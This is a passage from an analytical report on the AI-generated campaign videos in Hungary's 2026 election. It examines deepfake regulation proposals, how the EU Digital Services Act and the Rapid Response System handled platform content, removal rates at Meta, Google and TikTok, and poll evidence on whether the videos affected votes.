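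Krekó and colleagues recommend a law based on Denmark's approach. As they describe it, people may make or share AI content that depicts an identifiable person only with that person's explicit, informed consent, and content without consent should be removed. Under such a law, Magyar would have had to prove only that he had not agreed to the pension video, not that it damaged his honour or that Balázs Orbán meant to deceive anyone.

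Politicians rarely agree to let people mock them, so without an exception for satire, Viktor Orbán could have demanded the removal of any AI cartoon of himself, including harmless ones. But Fidesz would have claimed such an exception for many of NEM's videos, often with good reason. *Választási deepfake*, a Hungarian law article, treats freedom of speech as the main constitutional difficulty in regulating election deepfakes.

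Krekó and colleagues try to separate harmful videos from harmless ones by considering whether there was intent to deceive. A note by the Hungarian parliament's library (Országgyűlési Könyvtár, 2024) also describes deepfakes as content that people spread with intent to deceive. The AI Act's definition, which the note quotes, does not require that intent.

Intent makes sense as a moral test, but it is hard to prove, and the evidence is rarely as good as it was for the clip of Magyar smashing the cardboard figure. A narrower rule against realistic videos that show a candidate saying things they never said would be easier to apply. It would cover the pension deepfake but not the cartoons or the telephone call, which viewers could see were artificial.

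In Italy, the political parties signed a code of conduct on campaign deepfakes that the fact-checking organisation Facta had proposed. Krekó and colleagues suggest using the public's dislike of deepfakes to push for similar agreements elsewhere. A voluntary code poses little danger to free speech, because nobody has to sign it and no authority decides what people may publish.

Such a code would work less well in a campaign like Hungary's. Fidesz had much more to lose from a ban on AI attacks than Tisza did, and NEM was formally not a party. A useful code would therefore have to make parties responsible for the groups that campaign for them. Even then, it could not bind the anonymous pages and TikTok accounts.

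Demény and colleagues also want platforms to check the profiles of the largest political actors during campaigns and to refuse to advertise unlabelled deepfakes. Checking these profiles would be easier than searching all of Facebook, and it would have caught the pension video, whose publisher was well known.

### After the change of government

It is unclear whether Magyar's government, which took office in May, has done anything to turn the pledge into law. Mérték reports that after the election, a court ruled that investigators must also examine whether it was misappropriation to spend public money on government campaigns that made obviously false claims or smeared political opponents. The anti-corruption group K-Monitor thinks the decision could set a precedent. The ruling could matter for the AI war video that Orbán's government made, but it would not cover the pension video unless public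 money had paid for it.

Article 50 of the AI Act applies in Hungary whether or not the new government passes its own law. The NMHH, which Mérték criticised for its passivity during the campaign, is one of the two bodies Hungary has chosen to supervise the Act.

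## Why was the election called a European stress test?

Hardly anyone seems to have called the election a European stress test. The one clear example is a commentary on the University of Vienna's Eastblog from 2 March 2026, which described it as a stress test for voting under "media capture and algorithmically driven communication". The test was whether an election could be fair when the government's allies owned most of the media and platforms' ranking systems chose what people saw online.

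Other writers used similar phrases with different meanings. Liberties treated Hungary as an early test case for campaigning after Google and Meta stopped selling political ads. Political Capital (2026) called the election a "laboratory for information manipulation" from which illiberal leaders elsewhere could learn. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, had already called Germany's February 2025 election a "key test" of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

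Hungary was a hard case for the DSA because Hungarians rely on social media for politics more than most Europeans do. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, 55% of Hungarians said they used social media to follow political and social issues, compared with an EU average of 40%. For television, the figures were 53% in Hungary and 71% across the EU. The survey results appear in *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026), an account by the Hungarian media authority (NMHH) of what it did during the election.

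### What the DSA requires in an election

Article 16 of the DSA requires every service that hosts users' content to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal material. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks.

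None of these articles makes it illegal to post a false claim. O'Brien and Culloty (2026) explain in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* that the DSA targets risks from the way platforms work and leaves people free to express mistaken beliefs. A platform that left up the deepfake of Péter Magyar discussing pensions would not automatically have broken the DSA. The Commission would have to show that the platform's measures against deceptive election content were inadequate in general, which it could hardly do within a 50-day campaign.

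Only the Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35. The NMHH supervises platforms based in Hungary, none of which is large enough for those articles to apply, and Meta's European company is in Ireland. After Fidesz published its film of captors executing a girl's father, several people emailed the NMHH asking it to act. It replied that it had no power over content on Facebook. Many users also reported the film to Facebook, but it was still online when the NMHH finished its report on 13 May.

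The NMHH prepared for the election by meeting with Meta, TikTok, Google, X and Microsoft between November and February, and by holding a round table with platforms, the Commission and Hungarian authorities on 5 March. Agence Europe's *Hungary organises a round-table discussion with several online media platforms* (2026) called protecting the election's integrity "a tall order" because the prime minister himself was sharing AI disinformation about an opponent.

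The NMHH also set up channels for sending urgent reports to the platforms, tested how quickly they worked, and found no disruptions. This was the closest thing to a literal stress test, but it was mild because the NMHH had arranged it with the companies in advance. The NMHH does not mention any attempt to pass on the emails about the execution film.

According to the NMHH, nobody alerted it to any incident or risk that required it to act. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the authority had publicly announced that it could not deal with such content, so people had little reason to report it there. ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026) noted in March that several Hungarian institutions were overseeing online activity independently of one another.

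### How the Rapid Response System works

The Rapid Response System (RRS) lets fact-checkers and civil-society groups report election content to platforms through a faster channel. It comes from the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement that both platforms and these groups have signed. Under the rules on the code's *Elections* page, a fact-checker or group that finds a post, account or advertisement that seems to threaten the election first reports it in the ordinary way, then flags it through the RRS. The platform checks it against its own rules and decides what to do, if anything, but has not committed to removing flagged content.

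The Commission can't flag content, but the sources disagree about what else it does. The Code's website says it provides only logistical support, while Voltsichina and colleagues write that it "activates and coordinates" the system. The NMHH writes that the cooperation doesn't involve the Commission at all. That is too strong, since the Commission chairs the Code's taskforce and helped arrange meetings with platforms during an earlier Irish election.

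The RRS opened for Hungary on 16 March. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the system's 44 signatories had decided to open it the previous Friday, according to ANSA's *EU activates system to combat online disinformation ahead of Hungarian elections*. Under the Code's rules, however, the system opens automatically four weeks before a vote, which for the 12 April election was Sunday 15 March. It opened on the next working day, so the timing is not evidence that Brussels had singled out Hungary.

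The signatories first tried the system at the European Parliament elections in June 2024, although the European Conservative's *Brussels Moves To Police Hungary Vote* described it as "a new EU system". O'Brien and Culloty list later uses in France, Romania, Germany, Poland, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Ireland, so Hungary's election was at least the ninth to use it.

Fewer than 44 organisations could have flagged disinformation during Hungary's election, although Brussels Signal's *Who is behind DSA’s hunt for so-called ‘disinformation’ on Hungary?* (2026) refers to "the 44 organisations that can flag" it. The 44 signatories include the platforms, which receive the reports, and usually only groups that know the country and its language take part in a particular election. Voltsichina and colleagues name two organisations that supplied monitoring data in Hungary, Political Capital and Lakmusz,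 though others may have flagged content too.

X wasn't part of the RRS, because it left the Code in 2023. Monitors therefore couldn't use the RRS against most of the fakes that researchers attribute to Russia, which spread mainly on X.

### What the platforms removed

Voltsichina and colleagues collected the results for three companies.

| Platform | Reported by | What they reported | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
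| Meta | Political Capital | 1,739 items | 73% (61% of the ads) |
| Meta | Lakmusz | 86 links | 77% |
| Google | Political Capital | 15 ads | None |
| TikTok | Political Capital | 105 accounts | None |

Meta usually responded within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. It did not normally respond at weekends, so advertisers could run a banned ad fairly safely for two days.

The platforms can't be ranked by these percentages, because the monitors reported different things to each. An ad from a page that has already broken the ban many times is easier to judge than a network of accounts that may or may not belong to real people. The 105 TikTok accounts were also a single case, which TikTok could accept or reject as a whole, while Meta's percentage comes from more than a thousand separate decisions.

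A high removal rate can even indicate a problem. If an advertiser uploads the same video ten times and Meta removes it ten times, Meta's record improves, although the ad keeps coming back. A platform that blocked the advertiser after the first attempt would record far fewer removals.

Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 shows how much the rate at which platforms act on reports depends on what people report. O'Brien and Culloty, of EDMO's Irish branch, flagged 177 items, and the platforms acted on 87 of them, or 49%. But 49 of the items were election-day posts such as photographs of ballots, which are illegal in Ireland until the polls close, and the platforms removed or blocked all of those. They acted on only 30% of the rest, and on Facebook and Instagram only 10%, far below the 73% that Political Capital recorded in Hungary. The gap probably reflects the kinds of posts reported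 more than how much Meta cared about each country. Political Capital was reporting many ads that broke a simple ban, while the Irish monitors often reported false claims, which Meta's rules mostly allow.

The case against Google is stronger than the small number of ads suggests. The 15 ads promoted the Hungarian government's "National Petition", and Meta had removed substantially identical ads. Google neither removed the ads nor replied in writing to Political Capital's emails.

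The comparison is still slightly unfair, because Political Capital reported ads of a kind that Meta had already taken down, so Meta was bound to look better. Google may also have decided that a government petition was not a political ad. That would have been surprising a few weeks before an election, and Google should have explained it. Google's YouTube did better, acting on almost half of the items that the Irish monitors reported.

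TikTok said it had detected no current violations by the 105 accounts that had commented on Viktor Orbán's broadcasts. Voltsichina and colleagues complain that TikTok closed the cases very quickly and gave no information about its further examination. They are right that outsiders can't tell whether anyone properly looked at the accounts.

But TikTok's answer could be correct, and the company has acted on RRS reports when the violation was clearer. Democracy Reporting International reported 606 accounts in Germany, Romania and Poland, many of which impersonated politicians or parties, and TikTok removed 414 of them.

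### Did the platforms miss whole campaigns?

Voltsichina and colleagues mainly argue that the platforms judged items one at a time and failed to notice that they belonged together. Their best evidence comes from Kutyakalandok, one of the anonymous Facebook pages that advertised AI videos in a constituency near Budapest. In 111 of the 116 cases where one of its ads stopped running, the page launched another ad for the same video that day or the next. At one point it had 17 ads running for a single video.

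After Meta removed ads for being too violent, another of the pages replaced a video's opening shot of a helicopter going down with an ultrasound scan of an unborn baby. Meta then began removing the video for being political, which no edit could fix, so the page went back to the original version and kept uploading it.

Meta's public archive doesn't always show whether the company removed an ad or the advertiser stopped paying for it, so some of the 111 relaunches may have followed an ordinary end date. But whoever ran a page that nearly always advertised a video again within a day was clearly not giving up, and Meta could have seen this pattern more easily than any outside researcher.

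The charge that platforms judged content one item at a time is less convincing when applied to all three. Google ignored the ads it received rather than judging them individually. Meta removed two whole pages that Lakmusz had reported for unlabelled AI videos of politicians, but did nothing about a third. The removals were harsher than what Lakmusz had asked for, since Meta's own policy was to label such videos.

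TikTok often acted against whole networks. The NMHH lists six that the company removed between November 2025 and March 2026, with 428 accounts in total. In February, TikTok removed 107 accounts that had used AI-generated content to attack Tisza. It concluded that their operators were in Hungary, which supports the view that at least some of the anonymous AI videos on the platform had a domestic source.

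Voltsichina and colleagues argue that Google and TikTok may have breached Article 16 and that all three companies may have breached Articles 34 and 35. The Article 16 argument looks weak because that article covers reports of illegal content, and an ad that breaks Google's own policy isn't necessarily illegal. Articles 34 and 35 are a better basis, at least against Meta. It chose to ban political ads, but a ban that advertisers can get around by uploading the same file again isn't a very effective way to reduce risk.

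The platforms have not publicly answered this charge in detail. At the March round table, before most of these reports were published, they described their election measures and said they met the algorithm transparency requirements. Meta told Euronews that it rejected political ads once it had confirmed them. This is the practice critics object to, because Meta was waiting for each new copy to appear before acting.

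The Commission is not publicly known to have opened an investigation or imposed a penalty over the platforms' conduct in the Hungarian election, although Liberties addressed a monitoring brief to it four days after the vote. Voltsichina and colleagues later asked the Commission and national regulators for "ambitious enforcement action". They wrote that others still seemed able to exploit the weaknesses.

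As a different remedy, the NMHH has suggested examining whether Hungary's National Election Commission could order platforms to remove content that breaks election law. The commission normally decides within days, so this could be much faster than a DSA case. It would also give a national body power over campaign speech, and it would not help with content that is misleading but legal.

### Did the system interfere in the election?

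Fidesz and its supporters made the opposite criticism. Csaba Dömötör of Fidesz called the RRS "a clear interference into Hungarian elections" on Magyar's behalf, according to XpatLoop. US Vice President JD Vance, who was in Budapest to support Orbán, accused the EU of "one of the worst examples of election interference" he had ever seen. EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated but what comes next* reports that, the day before the vote, the US House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, published a letter describing the RRS as a tool for censoring pro-Orbán voices.

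Some American complaints were broader. Smith and Harris (2026), two Republican members of Congress, wrote to Ursula von der Leyen on 9 April about a "pattern of direct and indirect intervention" by EU institutions in Hungarian politics, media and civil society. Other lawmakers feared that the DSA could lead to the "censorship of Americans", according to the Kyiv Independent's *US lawmakers allege European Commission interference Hungary election*.

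The European Conservative's *Brussels' Rapid Response System* questions the system's impartiality because publicly funded organisations take part in it. These included Political Capital and Lakmusz, which were critical of Orbán's government and chose what to report. The argument behind these accusations is serious because monitors who reported only Tisza's opponents would have given Tisza an advantage, even if Meta had applied its rules correctly to every report.

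Under the rules, the platforms decide which content stays visible. This contradicts the stronger claim, made by critics quoted by Brussels Signal, that the system gives the monitoring organisations that power. The platforms often disagreed with the monitors. Meta left up more than a quarter of what Political Capital reported, and Google and TikTok removed nothing.

EDMO overstated the opposite case when it wrote in July that this kind of work "is about adding information, not removing it", because Meta removed roughly 1,270 of the items that Political Capital reported. A better defence is that the ads among them broke a ban that Meta chose to impose and that applied to every party.

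The published totals don't show how many of the reported items helped each party. Most of them probably helped Fidesz, because almost all the political ads that Political Capital found after the ban supported it. Political Capital is one of the organisations under suspicion, so TikTok's own records are a useful check. Of the 428 accounts in the six networks, 321 promoted Fidesz or attacked Tisza. The other 107 attacked Orbán or Fidesz, and 45 of those operated from Ukraine and posed as news sites. TikTok therefore acted against both sides and found more violations on Fidesz's side. Critics who think TikTok was biased too would need evidence that it spared pro-Tisza networks.

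The timing is also hard to reconcile with censorship. All eleven of the main AI videos from Fidesz and its allies came out before the RRS opened, and most had already been public for months. The most notorious one, the execution film, was still online after the campaign ended.

The European Conservative also objected that the Commission had presented no public evidence of foreign interference when the RRS opened. But the RRS opens before every national election in the EU, whether or not anyone has found interference, and it covers domestic content too. Gript reported that Regnier had presented the RRS in answer to a question about Russian disinformation, which invited the objection.

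The Russian-backed Global Fact-Checking Network repeated the censorship charge. On 26 March, TASS quoted it as saying that Brussels had handed "algorithms and NGOs the remote control" over the vote, and that platforms ignored how the opposition got around their rules. According to the known evidence on advertising, however, the proxies and anonymous pages that got around Meta's ban overwhelmingly helped Fidesz.

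Secrecy made all these accusations harder to answer. EDMO admits that until recently the public could not clearly see how the RRS worked, and that this left room for "legitimate concerns" as well as lies. It blames the platforms, which wanted to share as little as possible outside the Code's confidential taskforce. EDMO now tells its national branches to announce that they are taking part, publish the reports they send to platforms and later count the responses. EDMO (2026) also recommends a general analysis of the campaign, ideally within two weeks of the vote.

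EDMO says its branches followed these recommendations in Hungary. The guidelines date from June, two months after the election, so the Hungarian monitors presumably used an earlier version. If the branches publish every report, critics can check whether the monitors treated the parties equally, which would be more convincing than EDMO's assurances.

### What was new about Hungary?

Other European elections had already featured deepfakes. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording began to spread. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Nobody has publicly identified who made it. At the time, the DSA's rules for the largest platforms had applied for only about a month, and the RRS did not yet exist.

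Three days before Ireland's presidential vote, a fake report in the style of the national broadcaster showed the leading candidate announcing her withdrawal. YouTube quickly closed the account that posted it, "RTENewsAI". The platforms handled less dramatic fakes much less consistently. Of the 26 AI items that O'Brien and Culloty reported to them, they acted on 13, all on YouTube and TikTok. Facebook and Instagram did nothing about the five they received.

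The Slovak and Irish fakes came from obscure or unknown sources and appeared in the last days before the vote. In Hungary, the governing party and its allies were the main producers, and they published AI videos for half a year, mostly under their own names. Krekó and colleagues call this a turning point in campaign strategy.

Some of Hungary's other problems also occurred elsewhere. Cesarini's *Four general elections, four information battlegrounds* compares the country with Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta, which also voted in spring 2026. EDMO's summary of the comparison ranks the manipulation in Hungary as the most extensive. Bulgaria saw little use of AI. In Cyprus, as in Hungary, anonymous groups exploited weak enforcement of the rules on political ads, according to MEDDMO's *Ex-post Analysis of the Rapid Response System*. Malta is the closest parallel. A network of new websites and Facebook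 pages there used AI-assisted content to support the governing Labour Party, but nobody has proved who ran it.

AI-generated content that a governing party publishes openly is difficult for a system like the RRS to handle. Platforms have clear rules against fake accounts and impersonation, and they can enforce them without taking sides, as YouTube could by closing RTENewsAI. If Meta had removed the video in which von der Leyen telephones Magyar, it would have deleted a post that the prime minister had openly described as AI-made, two months before an election. That would have given Orbán's supporters a much stronger example of censorship than any they found.

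## Did the AI campaign change votes?

Nobody has shown that AI videos won or lost votes for Fidesz. The party lost heavily, but the result alone can't show whether the videos made its defeat smaller, made no difference, or drove away people who would otherwise have voted for it.

### What the polls can show

If the videos slowed Fidesz's loss of support, the party should have gained ground in the polls, or stopped losing it, in the weeks after they came out. If they had no effect, its support should have followed its earlier trend. If they drove voters away, its support should have fallen, most likely after the February film that caused the most outrage, in which captors execute a girl's father.

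The first of the eleven main videos appeared on 10 October 2025. The table shows support for Fidesz and Tisza, in that order, among people who had decided on a party.

| Pollster | Before the first video | November | Last poll before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medián | 38–51 | 40–50 | 37.9–55.5 |
| 21 Research Centre | 35–53 | 37–50 | 38–55 |
| IDEA | 38–49 | 39–47 | 37–50 |
| Závecz Research | 36–46 | 38–47 | 40–54 |
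| Publicus | 37–46 | 39–48 | 39–52 |
| Republikon | 35–43 | 33–45 | 40–49 |
| Nézőpont | 46–38 | 47–40 | 46–40 |

The first six pollsters were not aligned with the government, although several have links to opposition parties or newspapers. Nézőpont is close to Fidesz. Inside Hungary, excluding postal ballots, Fidesz received 36.3% of the vote and Tisza 55.8%. All six underestimated Tisza's lead, but they came much closer than Nézőpont, which showed Fidesz ahead.

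Fidesz averaged 36.5% across the six pollsters before the first video, just under 38% in November and just under 39% at the end. Tisza stayed at about 48% through the autumn, then rose to almost 53% as support for the smaller parties fell. Support for Fidesz therefore rose only slightly during the AI campaign. Its election result was lower than any of the six had predicted and almost the same as its average before the first video.

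The autumn polls are the best evidence that the videos helped Fidesz. Three of the six pollsters found that Tisza's lead had narrowed by three to five points by November, after NEM published its cartoon and its videos of a conscription raid and of Zelensky tracking app users. But in the same weeks Fidesz was attacking the supposed "Tisza tax", and somebody published the data of about 200,000 users of Tisza's app. Any of these could have reduced Tisza's support. Republikon's polls, meanwhile, showed Tisza's lead growing by four points.

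Polls show no consistent change in support for Fidesz after the execution film, although its known release date and the immediate argument it caused should make its effect easier to test. Medián started a poll on the day the film came out and found Fidesz at 35%, four points lower than in January, which may indicate a backlash. Polls by 21 Research Centre showed the party rising from 37% in early February to 39% in early March, so the film may have helped it. Publicus found Fidesz at 39% both before and after the release.

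These differences are about what chance alone would produce. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on Fidesz's share, and the margin on a change between two such polls is more than four. If the videos had changed the votes of one voter in a hundred, or more than 60,000 people, no ordinary poll would have detected it.

The polls are more useful for ruling out large effects. Tisza was already seven points ahead in Medián's poll of early November 2024, almost a year before the main videos appeared. The AI campaign therefore can't explain why Magyar became the favourite, although a backlash against it could have added to Tisza's lead.

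In its last estimate before the election, Medián (2026) also found that Fidesz had lost a quarter of its 2022 voters and that around one-eighth had gone to Tisza. Of those who had voted for Fidesz in June 2024, only 6% had switched to Tisza and 13% had become uncertain. Tisza gained more from elsewhere, attracting 47% of those who had voted for other parties in 2024 and 59% of those who had stayed at home. Since most of Tisza's new voters had not come from Fidesz, the question for them is whether the videos could have kept them from choosing Tisza.

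### Fear of war

Fidesz repeated its message about the war more than any other and used its most realistic AI film for it, so if AI had a large effect, it should show in opinions about the war. But in surveys by Policy Solutions, a Hungarian research institute, the share of people who perceived an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, Political Capital reported in July.

In Medián's survey of late March, 62% of respondents rejected the claim that Kyiv wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting with EU and NATO support, and 29% thought it might be true, according to European Pravda's *Poll shows whether Hungarians believe Orbán's claims about alleged threat from Ukraine* (2026). Among Tisza supporters, 92% rejected the claim, while 78% of Fidesz voters believed it.

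Undecided voters matter most here because Fidesz needed them. Political Capital found that 53% of them rejected the claim that Ukraine wanted to involve Hungary in the war, while 23% believed it. However, 37% said the Ukrainian government was more to blame for the tension between the two countries, compared with 28% who named the Hungarian government. Fidesz had apparently made some undecided voters dislike Ukraine without convincing them of the claim.

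The fall in fear is good evidence that the campaign missed its main aim, but the videos may still have had an effect. By 2026 Hungarians had lived next to the war for four years without being drawn into it, so fear would probably have fallen anyway, and it might have fallen further without the videos.

The comparison with 2022 suggests that AI did not determine whether this message worked. Péter Krekó, director of Political Capital, told Lakmusz that more than half of voters in 2022 believed the opposition would send men to the front. Fidesz persuaded them with television, billboards and ordinary advertising, a few weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2026 Fidesz had realistic AI-generated films of dying soldiers, but far fewer people believed a similar claim.

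A week before the vote, a real explosive device was found near the Serbian section of the TurkStream gas pipeline, but even that did not convince many people outside the Fidesz camp of the danger. In a Medián poll on 7 and 8 April, 59% of Fidesz voters considered it a serious threat and 18% thought it was a politically motivated provocation. Most undecided voters thought it was staged.

Many Fidesz voters also feared war before the execution film came out. *Hungary Election* (Gizińska, 2026), a briefing for the Warsaw think tank OSW, says 21 Research Centre surveyed this fear between 28 January and 2 February, more than two weeks before the film's release. The film could have strengthened the fear but not created it, though NEM's autumn videos might have contributed.

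### Other explanations for the defeat

Most researchers who have tried to explain the result think the government's whole system of persuasion, including its use of AI, stopped working. Their explanations are plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

By June 2025, 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister and 44% said the same of Orbán, according to Medián figures cited by Political Capital. More people also expected Tisza to win (42%) than Fidesz (38%). Demény and Krekó (2026) argue in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* that Fidesz had long benefited from seeming impossible to replace. Once it had a serious rival, voters could compare its claims with the rival's. The timing supports this explanation, since the change came before the main AI videos.

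Századvég, a pollster close to Fidesz, found almost the opposite in February 2026. In its survey, 54% called Magyar a risky choice, while only 39% called Orbán's direction risky. Government-aligned pollsters were badly wrong about the vote, which is a reason to doubt these figures too. But people can consider a new leader risky and still vote for them, so the figures might be partly right.

**Everyday concerns.** Tisza talked mainly about living standards, corruption, hospitals and schools. OSW's *Hungary election, no. 4* (2026) describes the worsening economy as a significant influence on voters, because Fidesz's support had depended largely on generous family benefits and controlled energy prices. Ésik (2026) gives more credit to Magyar's work in the countryside, which won over Orbán voters who were tired of corruption and poor results.

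After the election, Medián asked people to explain in their own words why Fidesz had lost. Daily News Hungary reported that corruption was the most common answer, at 49%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people already knew who had won and were explaining the whole country's vote rather than their own. A separate survey described by Good Authority, a political science website, found that voters cared only slightly more about domestic issues than about foreign policy, so they did not consider Fidesz's focus on foreign policy irrelevant.

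Viktor Zsiday predicted the number of Fidesz votes from economic data so well that Ágnes Urbán, the director of Mérték, thought researchers might have overestimated the effect of propaganda a bit. One accurate forecast could be luck, though, and Krekó was more sceptical. He said that both the economy and disinformation play a role and that it would take a study to compare them.

**Advance warnings.** Magyar used leaks and his knowledge of Fidesz to warn of attacks before they came. Psychologists call this *prebunking* or *inoculation*. People who have seen a weakened version of a misleading message, or learned how the manipulation works, are harder to persuade with the real one. Political Capital cites research on the idea going back to 1961. Demény and Krekó think voters therefore saw the attacks on Magyar as expected rather than as revelations.

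Journalists and experts gave similar warnings about Russia. In Medián's March survey, 48% of people thought Russian interference in the election was likely, compared with 26% for Ukrainian and 24% for EU interference. This suggests the warnings were more convincing than Fidesz's claims about Kyiv and Brussels. But people who already disliked Orbán had good reason to believe the warnings anyway, and nobody has compared voters who heard them with similar voters who didn't.

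Warnings also explain the failure of covert smears better than they explain the failure of NEM's videos, because viewers could tell without inside information that a film of Magyar on a red telephone was an attack.

**Fatigue.** Urbán thinks Fidesz used AI "too early and in too cheap a way". Pictures of Manfred Weber, the leader of the European People's Party, with Magyar on a leash were already circulating in the autumn. Urbán says most commenters objected to being shown such images, even on the Facebook pages of pro-government media. By spring, people had had months of practice with obvious fakes. Urbán's 82-year-old mother was among them, and had asked what AI was.

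People probably did become more suspicious. Still, Facebook commenters are not typical voters, and opponents of Fidesz comment on pro-government pages too. Medián's survey can't show whether people became harder to fool over the winter, because the published results don't indicate when they had been fooled.

Urbán also argues that Fidesz had already frightened people so much that it had nothing worse to threaten them with. During the 2024 campaign, state television showed which parts of Budapest an atomic bomb would destroy. Krekó called the 2026 campaign "second-hand" because the party reused old messages instead of finding a new problem it could promise to solve.

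**Independent online media.** Krekó and colleagues add that independent news sites had built a substantial audience despite government pressure and could challenge official claims. These sites exposed many fakes. But they were also publishing in 2022, so their existence alone can't explain why the result was so different. They could explain it only if their audience had since grown a lot or their reporting had become more damaging, and Krekó and colleagues don't give figures for either.

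Fidesz also seems to have misjudged how badly its campaign was going. Political Capital describes the friendly polls as "opium" for the governing camp. Telex's *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026), an inside account by the investigative outlet Direkt36, reports that in summer 2025 Orbán thought even a defeat would be temporary. According to a source close to him, he expected to watch the World Cup and then benefit from a better political mood by autumn. This misjudgment could explain why the party kept publishing war videos while fear of war was falling, so its persistence is not evidence that the videos worked.

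### Did the videos backfire?

Urbán suggests that researchers focused too much on how propaganda changed the minds of those who believed it. It may have mattered more that it angered everybody else, especially the young, and made them politically active. The record turnout fits this idea, but turnout would also rise in an election that the opposition could finally win.

Repsense, a company that analyses online discussion, provides the most detailed evidence of a backlash. It collected about 180,000 Facebook posts and comments from 19 December 2025 to 23 March 2026 and used software to group them by meaning into 162 "narrative threads". It then scored each thread on twelve measures, including how fast and how far it spread. It separately grouped more than 15,000 TikTok videos from December to April into 101 themes.

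In every case Repsense documented, posts exposing a pro-government operation spread faster and further than the operation itself, according to *Study*, a company release published by Baltic News. In the clearest example, which did not involve AI, eight or nine young men unfurled a four-metre Ukrainian flag in the crowd at Tisza's march on 15 March while photographers waited on balconies above. Within a day, the news site 444 had identified the men as members of a campaign agency linked to Fidesz. The stunt scored 28 on Repsense's index of viral intensity, and the exposure scored 44.

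According to the release, the same thing happened with the execution film. If so, many people on Facebook probably heard about the film from someone condemning it. Some viewers must have come to see what the outrage was about, so the film's 1.5 million plays are not a good measure of persuasion.

But none of this shows how anyone voted. According to the release, Facebook discussion overrepresents committed partisans, and the results are "a discourse map, not an opinion poll". A post exposing Fidesz could have spread quickly among people who were already voting for Tisza and never reached anybody else. The Facebook data also ended almost three weeks before the election and consisted of public posts and comments, so they would not show how many people watched one of NEM's advertisements without posting or commenting.

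The phrase "in every documented case" leaves it unclear how Repsense chose the cases. Stunts and fakes become well known partly because somebody exposes them, so a list of famous ones would contain many successful exposures and omit fakes that spread unnoticed.

Repsense also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a platform for detecting coordinated campaigns to governments, defence institutions and companies. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but outsiders can't easily check the scoring because Repsense offered the full report only to the media. The headline's claim that Hungarians "debunked Orbán's propaganda faster than it could spread" goes well beyond what the method can show.

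Fidesz's supporters would blame weak engagement on Facebook's rules. The European Conservative's *Facebook Rules 'Tilt Playing Field' Against Orbán* repeats MCC Brussels's complaint about them. The evidence for that complaint is poor, but likes and shares are a bad measure of persuasion for either side.

Political Capital's July study suggests that the AI campaign may have made even some Fidesz voters sceptical. The Hungarian edition says the campaign mainly strengthened existing supporters' views and won hardly any new supporters, partly because many Fidesz voters also reject the use of AI. The main evidence is the survey in which 90% of respondents called AI-made or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable.

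With a majority that large, most Fidesz voters must have agreed, but most of them voted for Fidesz anyway. People can dislike a party's methods and still prefer it to the alternative, and they may not connect the general question with their own side's videos. The survey therefore doesn't show that the videos lost Fidesz votes.

### Does 36% show that the campaign worked?

In April, Political Capital drew a different conclusion, writing that although Tisza had won a historic victory, Fidesz's "substantial electoral support of 36%" suggested that the Fidesz campaign had a significant impact. The two readings are compatible if the campaign kept existing supporters loyal without winning new ones.

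There is some evidence that the AI campaign changed votes. More than a third of voters stayed with Fidesz after its sixteen years in government, despite a weak economy and a series of scandals. Medián found that 16% of those who had not voted in 2022 now sympathised with Fidesz, so the party was still attracting some people. Most Fidesz voters also believed its central claim about Ukraine, which they could hardly have learned from their own experience.

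However, a party's vote share can't show what a campaign achieved unless we know what the party would have received without it. Fidesz's supporters may have chosen it for many other reasons, such as family benefits, religion, distrust of Magyar or habit. Their belief in the war message doesn't prove that it won their votes, because loyal voters tend to accept what their party tells them. Some would have believed the message because they already supported Fidesz.

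Political Capital's argument concerns the campaign as a whole, and it is weaker still when applied to AI. Fidesz already averaged 36.5% in the six polls from before the main AI videos. Crediting AI with the final 36% would require showing that Fidesz would otherwise have fallen. That is possible, perhaps because of the leaked calls between its foreign minister and Sergey Lavrov, but the vote share is not evidence for it.

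That loyalty more likely came from sixteen years of pro-government television and newspapers than from six months of AI videos. The videos could still have helped by reminding people of what they already believed, which is roughly what Political Capital means by reinforcement.

### Why nobody has isolated the effect of AI

The effect of AI-generated content is very hard to separate from other influences on voters. The telephone video, for example, repeated the slogan "He cannot say no to them", which was also on billboards. NEM paid Meta to promote the video, and pro-government media were making the same accusation. If a voter came to believe that Magyar took orders from Brussels, the cause could have been the AI images, the message itself, the paid promotion or the other media coverage.

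Tisza supporters were much more likely than Fidesz supporters to report seeing AI videos, so comparing people who reported seeing them with people who didn't would be misleading. It would suggest that watching attacks on Magyar made people vote for him.

Asking people after the election doesn't work well either. Telex (2026) reported that only 26% of respondents in a Medián poll taken between 15 and 20 April said they had voted for Fidesz, although the party's actual share was 39%. Some Fidesz voters had evidently forgotten how they voted or didn't want to admit it, and others may have declined to take part. If people can't reliably report their vote a week later, they probably don't know whether a video from October changed it.

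Polls often miss by three or four points without any deepfake, so a gap between polls and results is weak evidence that a deepfake changed votes. Researchers have sometimes tried to estimate a deepfake's effect from this gap, as Demény and colleagues do for the fake recording of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia in 2023. Polls in the last week had put Smer 0.5 and 1.5 points ahead of Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, and Smer won by almost five. Demény and colleagues conclude that the impact was "visible in the results".

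The Irish example shows the problem more clearly. Support for Catherine Connolly fell from 44% to 40% in polls around the time of the fake withdrawal video, but she then won with 63% of first-preference votes. If the deepfake caused the four-point drop, something else would have to explain the 23-point rise. The polls probably included undecided people, so small changes in them are a poor guide to the result.

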